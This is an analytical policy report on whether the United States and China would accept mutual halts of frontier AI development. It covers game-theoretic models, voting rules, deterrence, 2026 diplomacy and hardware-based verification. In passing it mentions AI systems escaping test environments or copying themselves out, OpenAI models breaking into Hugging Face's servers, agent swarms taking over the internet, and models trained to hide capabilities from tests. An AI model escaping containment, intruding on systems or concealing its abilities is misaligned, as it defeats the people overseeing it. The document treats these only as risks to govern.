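Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that losing to another country is probably better than a nuclear war or an AI takeover, although they value all three at zero in their model. The difference matters when the leader is close to indifferent between racing and signing. If losing safely were worth 0.3, racing at a 20% risk would be worth 1.01 to the leader instead of 0.96, and it would refuse to sign. A government would be more willing to sign if it thought losing the race meant being conquered than if it expected only to lose influence.

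The model also assumes that the risk of catastrophe from a race is fixed. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state with a very large advantage could give up some of it to make its work safer. Suppose the leader slowed down enough to cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, and its chance of winning fell only from 80% to 75%. Its expected payoff would be 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75, again about 1.01, and it would prefer this careful race to the agreement. The United States may find this option especially attractive because it would need nobody's permission, but its lead would have to be long enough that slowing down wouldn't greatly reduce its chance of winning.

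Both states in the model also agree about the risk. With the numbers above, the laggard would sign regardless of its estimate of the risk, because a 20% chance of winning something worth 1.5 is worth at most 0.3. An agreement therefore depends on the leader's estimate, although the laggard's beliefs still affect whether it would cheat.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls this situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if it is confident that the other will also hold back. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper argues that a race is too dangerous to be worth starting if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that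 adding cumulative existential and systemic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much gloomier conclusion about a race that is already under way. If a catastrophe would ruin both sides regardless of who caused it, a state that waits is still exposed to its rival's mistakes. The harm from a catastrophe therefore counts equally against moving first and waiting, so it cancels out. In Tan's model, neither a worse potential catastrophe nor smaller disasters along the way would slow the race.

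Tan contrasts this with *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which models states before the race begins. According to Tan, the paper finds that mutual restraint can be stable once the harm from losing control of AI exceeds the advantage of being first. The two results are compatible because Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given, while Abraham and colleagues let both sides choose.

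Tan's argument is persuasive against stopping alone, but weaker against a mutual veto. A state that could stop its rival would reduce the danger by waiting, so the risk would no longer cancel out. Even without a veto, the risk would not cancel out exactly if one side were more careful than the other. The argument is still a reason for governments to negotiate early, because a state that believes its rival is about to finish has little reason to wait for a treaty.

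Third countries make an agreement between the two leading powers less attractive. If losing is worth nothing and the risk is 20%, a 5% chance that another country would win during the halt is enough to make the leader refuse. Roussel and colleagues expect more players to shrink the range of conditions in which a moratorium is rational. Finke designs a withdrawal clause around this problem. In the scenario Finke considers most representative, a country that is outside the agreement and had been far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit.

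An agreement that is rational at first may also stop being rational later. In Gan's illustrative game, a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country and a race is worth 1.0, so neither would accept verification that lowered its payoff by more than 1.5. But deterring cheating requires more monitoring as computing power grows. After subtracting the burden of monitoring, the pause is worth 1.04 to each country at 18 months but only 0.70 at 24 months, when both would rather race.

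In this example, cooperation remains worthwhile until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost month 32, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. If a country needs one month to restart its program after discovering cheating, the limit falls to about month 15. These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose without evidence, but they suggest that a government could sincerely sign a five-year halt and later have good reason to leave, even if nobody had cheated. A country that expects its rival to race will also race, even when cooperation is worthwhile.

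### Votes that states would obey

A state that wants to keep an agreement may still want to defy a particular halt. No police force can make a great power obey, so an international council depends on outvoted states choosing to comply. *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2006) studies which voting rules can work without outside enforcement.

In the model, which their 2003 working paper sets out in full, members repeatedly decide whether to take an action that works only if everyone takes part. A universal halt is roughly such an action. Each member gets the same benefit, but for some the cost is higher than the benefit. A member that loses a vote can defy it and save the difference, but the others then stop cooperating with it. It therefore obeys only if

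cost − benefit ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × average value of a decision.

The discount factor δ measures how much a government values the next decision compared with the present one. It is lower if the government is impatient or unstable, if decisions are rare, or if cooperation may soon end anyway.

With the payoffs from one of Maggi and Morelli's examples, a halt is worth 1 to each of two powers and costs each either 0.5 or 1.2. If the two costs are equally likely and each power's cost is independent of the other's, a rule that lets either power order a halt is worth an average of 0.2 per decision to each power, compared with 0.125 if both must agree. A power facing the higher cost would be 0.2 better off defying a halt, so it obeys only if its discount factor δ is at least 0.5. If the higher cost is 1.4, it would gain 0.4 by defying, and δ must be at least 0.73.

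When δ is too low, only unanimity works, because it never requires a state to act against its own interests. Raising the threshold for a majority vote, say from nine votes to ten, would mean fewer halts, but a state that lost a vote would be just as tempted to ignore the order.

Maggi and Morelli also find that an organisation may do best to decide technical questions by majority and high-stakes questions by unanimity. The European Union's separate rules for foreign policy fit this pattern. Halting frontier AI would be among the highest-stakes decisions. A government that expected someone to win the race within a few years would also see few future decisions to protect, so its δ would be low. Majority votes would then be least reliable when a halt mattered most.

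The United States and China do not fit the model's assumption that members are alike and do not know which side of future disputes they will be on. Maggi and Morelli expect, but do not prove, that if some members have less to lose from a breakup, the best workable rule may give those members a veto. They do show that majority rule is easier to sustain when members have similar preferences, and that payments from the winners of a vote to the losers can help. If δ is low enough, majority rule is unworkable even with payments.

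Secure chips could change this result by providing the enforcement that international organisations lack. Maggi and Morelli find that some form of majority rule usually serves members better than unanimity when outside enforcement is available. But the chips would have to enforce a halt on a government that controlled the buildings they were in.

Without such chips, the two powers would be most likely to obey a consensus rule. In the earlier example, however, that rule missed so many dangerous programs that the leader would not sign. If better testing let each power recognise 95% of dangerous programs instead of 80%, a consensus rule would leave a risk of about 2%, well within what the leader could accept. A shared way of testing models might therefore do more to make a veto acceptable than a cleverer voting rule.

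### What refusing would bring

These calculations assume that a state is free to race if it refuses an agreement. In practice, refusing may leave it worse off than this assumes, because rivals can restrict its supplies or threaten its facilities.

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's AI development by limiting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to the country. China has no vote on these controls and no guarantee that they will end. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres goes further. Chinese companies can still train models on the chips they have, make or smuggle, so the controls fall short of a full foreign veto. But Beijing would face foreign limits on its program even if it refused a treaty. If a mutual veto replaced some of the controls, China might have more say over its own program than it does now.

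Export controls lower China's chance of winning a race, which gives it more reason to accept an agreement, even an unequal one. But they also raise America's chance, which gives it less reason to sign. If the leader's chance of winning rises from 80% to 90%, racing at a 20% risk is again worth 1.08, so the leader refuses. It would sign only if it believed the risk was above 26%. Controls could therefore help the United States obtain better terms while making it less interested in an equal treaty.

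This leverage may not last. Aarne and Petrie note that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips, and that states could spread production so that no bloc could make the chips alone. China is trying to reduce its dependence, and if its government expected to succeed, it would have reason to postpone an agreement. The United States is also vulnerable, since it relies on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, and in 2025 China restricted exports of several rare earths that American manufacturers need.

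A state that refuses might also face sabotage. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the major powers are heading for a standoff they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) summarises the argument that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. Threats of sabotage would hold both sides back.

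If this is right, each power already has an informal right to stop the other, and a modest threat could change the leader's decision. In the earlier case with a 10% risk of catastrophe, the leader refuses to sign because racing is worth 1.08. If there is also a 25% chance that its rival would disable its project, and the resulting conflict would leave the leader with 0.6, racing is worth only 0.75 × 1.08 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.96, and the leader signs. It would sign at any chance of successful sabotage above about 17%, as long as signing removed the threat.

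A formal veto could also have advantages over an informal one. A treaty can require evidence, limit how long a halt lasts and specify who decides when it ends, whereas sabotage gives the target no chance to argue its case first and might start a war. Supporters of MAIM themselves mention inspections and joint off-switches as ways to make the standoff safer.

Critics doubt that the threat would work so predictably. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that states may miss real advances or attack ordinary activity they mistake for a dangerous project. These are again missed and wrongful halts, but with no agreed procedure for correcting them. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, and that the uncertainty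 makes miscalculation more likely. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think deterrence would at least slow both sides, while a race would speed them up. But they warn that well-funded projects, perhaps with state backing, may become very hard to sabotage by cyberattack. Deterrence would then depend on threats to strike data centres with missiles, which they consider dangerously unstable. A government might also doubt that its rival would risk a nuclear war to destroy a data centre, and would then have less reason to accept the rival's demand to stop.

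Threats would be a poor basis for a treaty even if they worked. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening force in violation of the UN Charter. Export controls would not normally count as force, but a threat to bomb data centres probably would. A government that signed under pressure would also have a strong reason to leave once it could protect its facilities or make its own chips.

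Some analysts would rather make the competition less dangerous than rely on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay written for a project of the research organisation RAND, proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026), also from RAND, proposes that the United States become more resilient and better able to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or restrict its pace. Such measures would reduce the pressure to strike first. They would also make losing the race less disastrous, so a leading state that was barely willing to accept a foreign veto might decide it no longer needed one.

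## What the United States and China have said and done

In the simple model of the last section, a leading country that sees little danger in a race refuses to sign, while a country that is behind signs readily. The public record to December 2026 largely fits this pattern. President Trump rejects international control of AI and calls fears of catastrophe a hoax, while China's leaders ask for cooperation and common rules. But no joint announcement lets either government halt the other's frontier AI program, and China's calls for cooperation don't show whether it would accept such a power.

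### Trump's refusal

On September 22, 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He said he would not stifle something that would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, though the Justice Department would watch it closely. This account comes from *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency.

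His officials had already taken this position in June. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told a meeting of American partners in Washington that governments should see AI mainly as an opportunity, not as something to restrict. He urged them to seek "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. At the same event, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau called it a myth that global governance of AI was developing in the UN or in China's proposed world AI organisation, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). By Helberg's definition, a state loses innovation sovereignty if its researchers have to stop, even if it agreed to the stop in advance.

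Those speeches were about global bodies, so they are weaker evidence about a bargain with China alone than Trump's remarks to reporters on September 26, just after a three-day summit with Xi Jinping. He said he would rather not "integrate" with China on AI because the United States was so far ahead: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) adds that he ruled out putting brakes on AI and compared the warnings about it to those about climate change, which he also calls a hoax. By "integrate" he may have meant pooling research, which a mutual veto would not require. But verifying a halt would require each side to open its program to some extent, and Trump's objection applies to that too.

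Trump therefore gave two reasons to refuse: that America was ahead and that there was no real danger. Either reason could weaken if the lead shrank or a serious accident changed his mind, so his current refusal is limited evidence of what he would do in a crisis. Otherwise, he seems unlikely to change his position. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he again opposed global rules on November 19, warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

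Trump's statements are also an imperfect guide to his government's actions. Hours before he told reporters that the United States should not cooperate with China on AI, the White House announced a new AI dialogue with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on part of that agreement the weekend before.

### Company leaders who want to slow down

Many leaders of the companies that would have to halt AI development disagree with the president. On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He wanted companies to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together. He also asked democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with "authoritarian powers" such as China. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Sam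 Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call, and that Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement. Jensen Huang, then head of the chip designer Nvidia, thought the risks were overblown.

Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that might bankrupt them. He took this as a sign that something was wrong with their story, but it could equally mean that they were sincere. His former AI adviser David Sacks had a better argument. Established companies may want rules that hold back newer rivals, and they would face huge liability claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. These motives are plausible, and talks that slowed Chinese competitors would serve them too. But ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown and that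 Altman also scaled back his company's development. Slowing down requires a sacrifice, so it is better evidence of sincerity than an essay.

Even so, these executives were asking for much less than a foreign veto. Amodei wanted governments to negotiate with China about the pace of development, not to give a Chinese official the power to stop a training run in California. He also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and endanger American security. Sacks defended voluntary pauses. He said he would support any company that slowed down because its unreleased models scared it, but told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

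The pressure has had some effect at home. In early October, Trump announced a voluntary accord on AI concerns, signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the accord and another refusal by Trump to cooperate with Beijing.

Congress has done less. Some lawmakers agree that AI should slow down, but Garekar found the parties divided and no firm plan, only loose proposals ranging from rules on biological and nuclear risks to a ban on superintelligent AI. A few sympathetic members would make little difference to a treaty's chances in the Senate. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, argues that the administration and its allies are isolated in wanting development to accelerate without government ground rules. Even if they are isolated in the public debate, the president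 negotiates treaties, and nobody can force him to start talks.

### Washington already stops its own companies

The same administration has been willing to interrupt a leading developer. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because officials feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. The models were unavailable until July 1, and Landau gave his speech praising free enterprise during that time. Asia Society describes the order as a ban on foreign nationals using Fable 5, but Anthropic suspended both models entirely.

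Garekar calls this power a "kill switch" and notes that the government had to rely on export law for it because no law deals specifically with AI safety. Export controls cover transfers abroad and to foreigners, so they work much better for ordering a company to stop offering a finished model than for ordering it to stop training a new one. In June, Trump ordered voluntary pre-release testing, for which the government wants up to 30 days with each model, but this doesn't give the government a better way to stop training.

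The June withdrawal strongly suggests that Washington can act within days on disputed evidence of danger, and that a large American company will obey. It also makes Trump's later promise of no brakes look less absolute. But American officials chose the target and the grounds for the ban, and they ended it themselves after 19 days. A foreign veto would take those choices away from them. Judging by its actions, the administration objects more to outside control than to stopping a model.

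The order may also have done harm that a future government would remember. Asia Society suggests that it led companies and governments abroad to consider relying less on American AI, and to look at Chinese open-source models that no American order could switch off. A leading country that stops alone can lose customers as well as time, which is an argument for the United States to stop together with China, if it stops at all.

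### Human control and common rules

China's leaders sound much more willing. At the White House on September 24, Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control" (The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026)). A month later, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told American visitors that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)).

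Neither phrase commits China to much. Human control is about the relationship between people and machines, so a government that believes it controls its own models can say it already meets that goal. Rules and standards would bind China, but they sound more like limits fixed in advance than a rival's power to order a stop. American sceptics who expect China to exploit any limit will discount both phrases, with some reason. China's willingness to accept inspections of its own data centres would be a better test than either phrase.

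China's official documents support global governance but also strongly defend sovereignty. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi launched in October 2023, supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. It also affirmed every country's equal right to develop and use AI, and opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development. This objection was clearly aimed at American chip controls, but an American right to halt Chinese training would also obstruct China's development. To reconcile such a right with the Initiative, China would have to argue that it had consented and that the right was mutual.

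Wang was more explicit after the September summit. The two governments had agreed to build their relationship on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and Wang said respect meant respecting each other's sovereignty, development path and core interests, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). This was Wang's interpretation, not a joint definition. Of the three words, reciprocity fits a mutual veto best, because each side would hold the same power over the other.

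China's preference for the UN also does not necessarily mean it would accept a foreign veto. It can veto any order from the Security Council, and the General Assembly cannot issue one, so China could support UN governance wholeheartedly and still expect never to receive an order it opposes. Xi promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, the body Landau mocked, at a summit of Pacific leaders in November 2025. It would have its headquarters in Shanghai. China has presented it mainly as a way to coordinate standards and help poorer countries use AI, which would not require the power to halt anyone's program.

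There is better evidence that Chinese officials take the danger seriously. In September 2025 a national standards committee, guided by the internet regulator, published version 2.0 of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework. It explicitly covers loss of control and misuse in cyberattacks and in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and it grades risks by severity. Asia Society calls it the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks. The framework is nonbinding, so developers do not have to stop when a risk reaches a certain grade. But countries would have to agree on what the dangers are before they could agree on a rule for stopping, and the framework lists many of the risks that worry Western researchers.

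### Chinese support for a pause button

At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that people must be able to "press the pause button" at critical moments. He did not say who would decide to pause, or whether one country could impose a pause on another.

Some leading Chinese scientists have gone further. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, have signed statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The first statement, from October 2023, proposed immediately shutting down any AI system that crossed certain red lines, along with every copy of it, and called on governments to cooperate on preserving the ability to do this. A second, written in Beijing in March 2024, suggested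 making access to global markets depend on an international audit of whether a country's AI rules met shared standards.

These proposals come closer to a binding halt than anything Xi or Wang said at the 2026 summits. However, the auditors would examine a country's regulations, which is less intrusive than examining its laboratories, and the 2023 statement did not give one state the right to shut down another's system. The signatories cannot negotiate for China, but Asia Society expects them to matter as a source of technical expertise and trust. Their signatures show that prominent scientists in China can publicly endorse mandatory shutdowns.

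Inspection is more sensitive, and each side suspects the other's motives. According to Asia Society, Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can properly assess a model's safety without access to it. In Washington, this can sound like a request for American technology. Beijing sees American laboratories' close cooperation with their government as a sign that the laboratories are joining the national-security state, so a Chinese official might treat an American inspection request as spying.

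China can also stop its own developers. To offer a generative AI service to the public, a company must register it with the internet regulator, which requires a security assessment of the underlying model. This requirement is more routine than the power Washington used in June, since it applies to every such service, but both cover a model's release, not its training.

In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reported that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps, and would exempt technology already public. The ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse. The draft would not limit how capable Chinese AI can become,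 but it suggests that Beijing, like Washington, increasingly treats its models as strategic assets. A government that guards its models more closely will probably be slower to show them to foreign inspectors.

### From Geneva to Washington

The two governments first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Biden affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026 Asia Society still considered this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva channel did not continue after the American presidency changed hands. Asia Society thought this was mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran it without technical experts or authority over frontier models. A Chinese government considering a long halt would have to ask whether the next American president would keep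 it.

Talks revived in 2026 despite tensions. Shortly before Trump visited Beijing in May, his science adviser accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies (Axios, *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, 2026). Beijing nevertheless announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the visit, but by July Washington had issued no matching statement. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

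Both governments put the dialogue in writing in September, after Xi's visit to Washington. China's Foreign Ministry listed eight results of the summit in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The seventh sets up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's wording was almost identical, except that it called the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's new name for AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

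The new name, "Super Intelligence Dialogue," makes the agreement sound more ambitious than it is. The MIRI draft treaty uses "superintelligence" only for AI far beyond human abilities, but White House documents now use the term for any AI. The dialogue may therefore never discuss the kind of AI that Scher and colleagues want to ban.

The governments even described the change of name differently. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American choice, and kept writing "AI". The difference is minor, but it shows how easily the two governments can give different accounts of an agreement when they publish separate texts.

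The incident channel is the most practical result. If American models broke into a Chinese company's servers, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face in July, officials could use it to explain quickly that the breach was an accident and not a state attack. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it is unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other. A halt would require much more, because the two governments would have to agree on what evidence justified a stop, who judged it, how inspectors checked compliance and who could end the halt, none of which the published list mentions.

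Trump said that he and Xi had not spent much time on AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, although analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. The channel could still be useful later. If the two governments used it to share information about a dozen accidents, they would be better placed to agree on what makes a program dangerous, and a consensus rule would need that agreement to work.

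### "Guardrails" in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, their third summit of the year. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety. Neither government published the guardrails. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but did not define the term, so he may have meant AI in general. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, and Xi again asked for coordination on AI risks.

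Bessent gave the most specific account the next day, when he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports two versions of how he described the agreement. In one, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover a drone choosing a target. In the other, no major military operation should start without a human being involved, which might cover only the order to begin an attack.

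Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it will work. If the narrower version is correct, both armed forces could probably comply without changing anything. The agreement goes further than the one in Lima because it isn't limited to nuclear weapons. But it restricts only how armed forces use AI, so both countries remain free to train whatever they like.

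Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and that this competition would not affect the military agreement. He may be right, since keeping a human in the chain of command does little to reduce the leading country's advantage. But a halt would stop the work that produces that advantage. It is therefore risky to infer from the Shenzhen understanding that the two governments are gradually moving towards accepting halts.

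Their actions that week pointed towards more competition. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) found that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved despite the leaders' warmth. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main issue left to settle.

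### What the public thinks

American voters seem more cautious about AI than their president. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 adults, 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proved safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for a halt, which is a reason for some caution about its choice of questions. In a University of Maryland survey published in 2024, roughly three-quarters of respondents, who were shown arguments on both sides, favoured an international agency that could inspect large AI projects. Garekar reports that opinion on AI and data centres soured further before the 2026 midterm elections.

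Neither poll included a question about whether a Chinese official should be able to stop an American company. Support would probably fall sharply once opponents of a treaty described it that way, just as many people who like arms control in general dislike particular treaties. The polls suggest that an American president who wanted a halt could find public support for one, but they are weak evidence that the public would push a reluctant president to accept a foreign veto.

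There is little comparable evidence from China. In April 2023, after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, a Beijing research centre led by the scientist Zeng Yi surveyed several hundred people online. Only about a quarter supported the pause, while about nine in ten wanted a safety and ethics framework for every large model. The sample did not represent the country, and AI has changed a great deal since then. Public opinion also constrains the Chinese leadership less on a question like this, because Xi could agree to a mutual halt without having to win a vote on it.

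## Concessions that might change the answer

A government that would refuse an open-ended foreign veto might accept a narrower one. Negotiators could limit how long a halt lasts and what it covers, pay a state for accepting it, guarantee that state a say, or make the agreement easier to leave. In the model used earlier, a concession helps only if the reduction in expected loss from wrongful halts, plus any other benefits, outweighs the increase in danger that goes unstopped.

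### Short halts and a yearly quota

A halt could expire after 30 days unless the parties renewed it. This limit would address the fear of an endless halt and would help the leading country most. A 30-day targeted halt would shorten the United States' seven-month lead by about one month. But the halt could still continue indefinitely if the state that called it could renew it alone.

How much protection is lost depends on how long a repair takes. A laboratory can probably tighten the security around its test machines in a month. Nobody knows how long it would take to correct a model with goals its makers did not intend, and training could resume on day 31 with that problem unsolved.

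Hardware enforcement makes a short halt harder to design. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first part of the series that includes Aarne and Petrie's study, explains that an expiring licence is the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a signal to stop. A chip with an expiring licence stops unless someone renews it, whereas a program under an expiring halt is meant to resume automatically. If the chips needed a rival's signature to restart, the rival could make a 30-day halt permanent by not signing. Letting either power's signature restart them would solve this, but a state could then ignore a longer halt.

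A yearly quota would limit how long a rival could halt a program. The same idea led Soviet negotiators to drop their veto over test-ban inspections. With a quota of two 30-day halts, a rival could stop a program for at most 60 days a year, or 16% of the time. Even if the halts were targeted, a trailing country that used both every year would need three and a half years to erase a seven-month lead, other things being equal.

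The quota of two halts a year for each state gives up little protection if real dangers are rare and a lot if they are common. If serious warning signs appear at random, once a year on average, the chance of three or more in one year is 8%. At an average of three a year, it is 58%. A treaty could reduce the loss of protection by not counting any halt that independent tests later justified.

### Agreed evidence

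Before the September 2026 talks, China's state broadcaster published a post that many observers read as Beijing's conditions. According to the Center for American Progress, the broadcaster wanted the two countries to distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition. It also insisted that any rules the United States proposed bind American companies equally. The Center recommends starting with a narrow definition of a genuine threat and widening it later.

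A definition of what justifies a halt might cover a model that breaks out of its test environment or copies itself to outside servers. Requiring such evidence before a halt addresses the fear that a rival would use its veto on a pretext. The requirement helps the leading country more, because that country expects to be accused more often, but it would also protect China from an American halt on vague grounds.

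An independent tester could decide whether the evidence met the standard. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for AI companies, includes a version in which one auditor tests several developers' models. If any model fails, all the developers pause until they reach set safety thresholds. Governments would have difficulty finding an auditor that both sides trust with their models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that secure chips could run a secret test on a secret model and reveal only the result, and it reports that a prototype exists. The test has to be secret because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to hide what it can do.

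How much a test requirement helps depends heavily on the test's accuracy. In the earlier example, where the leader sees a 20% risk of catastrophe and the rival calls every program dangerous, the leader could tolerate losing only 5% of the agreement's value in each wrongful halt. If a halt also required a failed test, which 95% of dangerous programs and 10% of harmless ones would fail, the chance of a wrongful halt would drop from 80% to 8%, and the leader could tolerate a loss of about 37%. But if the test caught only 80% of dangerous programs, the remaining risk would be enough by itself to make the leader refuse.

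Evidence that a program is safe to restart is even harder to specify. In a case Finke describes, paid testers attacked a system for a total of 3,000 hours, and none of them made it produce harmful output in all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty allowed a restart only when no attack succeeded, a program might never restart, but a weaker standard could pass a dangerous model.

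Counting accidents would be a poor substitute for testing. Finke warns that someone who wanted to keep limits in force could cause incidents deliberately, and cites a database that attributed 211 of the 370 AI incidents it recorded in 2025 to malicious actors.

### Making the caller stop too

A rule that any state calling a halt must also stop its own program would address the leading state's fear of losing its lead, but it would weaken the lagging state's leverage. The rule would still meet the Chinese broadcaster's demand for equal treatment.

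This rule discourages honest warnings as well as false ones. Suppose the caller would lose 1 in a catastrophe and 0.1 by stopping its own program. It would call a universal halt only if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above 10%. If it could stop its rival without any loss to itself, it would act on much weaker suspicions, some of which would be right. A government whose companies were about to release a profitable model might also keep quiet about evidence against a competitor.

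Each state would worry that if it stopped first, the other might not follow. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes that owners lock their own chips to a set of rules for a fixed time, with no way to undo the lock early, and prove to the other side that they have done so. The two sides could take turns locking a fraction of their chips. If they locked a tenth at a time, the side that went first would never have more than a tenth of its chips locked without a matching step from the other. They could also promise to renew their locks well before the old ones expired, so that a missed renewal would give early warning. These locks would prevent cheating only on the chips each side declared.

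### What keeps running during a halt

A government would find a halt easier to accept if hospitals and businesses could keep using AI. The hardware proposal includes a baseline ruleset, a fixed set of permissions that a chip returns to when its licence or current rules expire. The ruleset would allow any computation on a small cluster if its outside connection was too slow for it to join a larger one. It would also allow approved workloads on larger clusters, such as running a particular model with particular safeguards. Many chips used only to run models for customers might then never need a licence.

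Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights, since no later vote could take away the permissions it grants. The baseline addresses the fear that a rival could shut down the digital economy. It probably helps the United States more than China, because American companies would keep selling better models throughout a halt. To balance this, the treaty could give China access to some of those models.

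The permissions are both reassuring and dangerous because no one can revoke them. A model that looked safe when governments approved it might later prove useful for building weapons or doing AI research. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that manufacturers could not repair a security flaw in the fallback rules without the chip owners' cooperation. A state that could approve its own workloads could escape the halt altogether. Permissions that expired after several years would be a better compromise, since a hospital could still plan around them.

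Exemptions for military systems would give up far more protection. They address both governments' fear of being disarmed during a halt, but a state could move its frontier AI program onto a military base. At full capacity, an exempt site with 50,000 H100s would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than six hours. The exemption would also be hard to enforce through the chips themselves. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a chip could detect whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was carrying packages or bombs.

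A narrower exemption would let armed forces keep running the AI systems they already use but would stop military training runs along with civilian ones. Inspectors would still have to count chips at some secret sites. The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions does not specify which systems are military or who may check them.

### Paying for restraint

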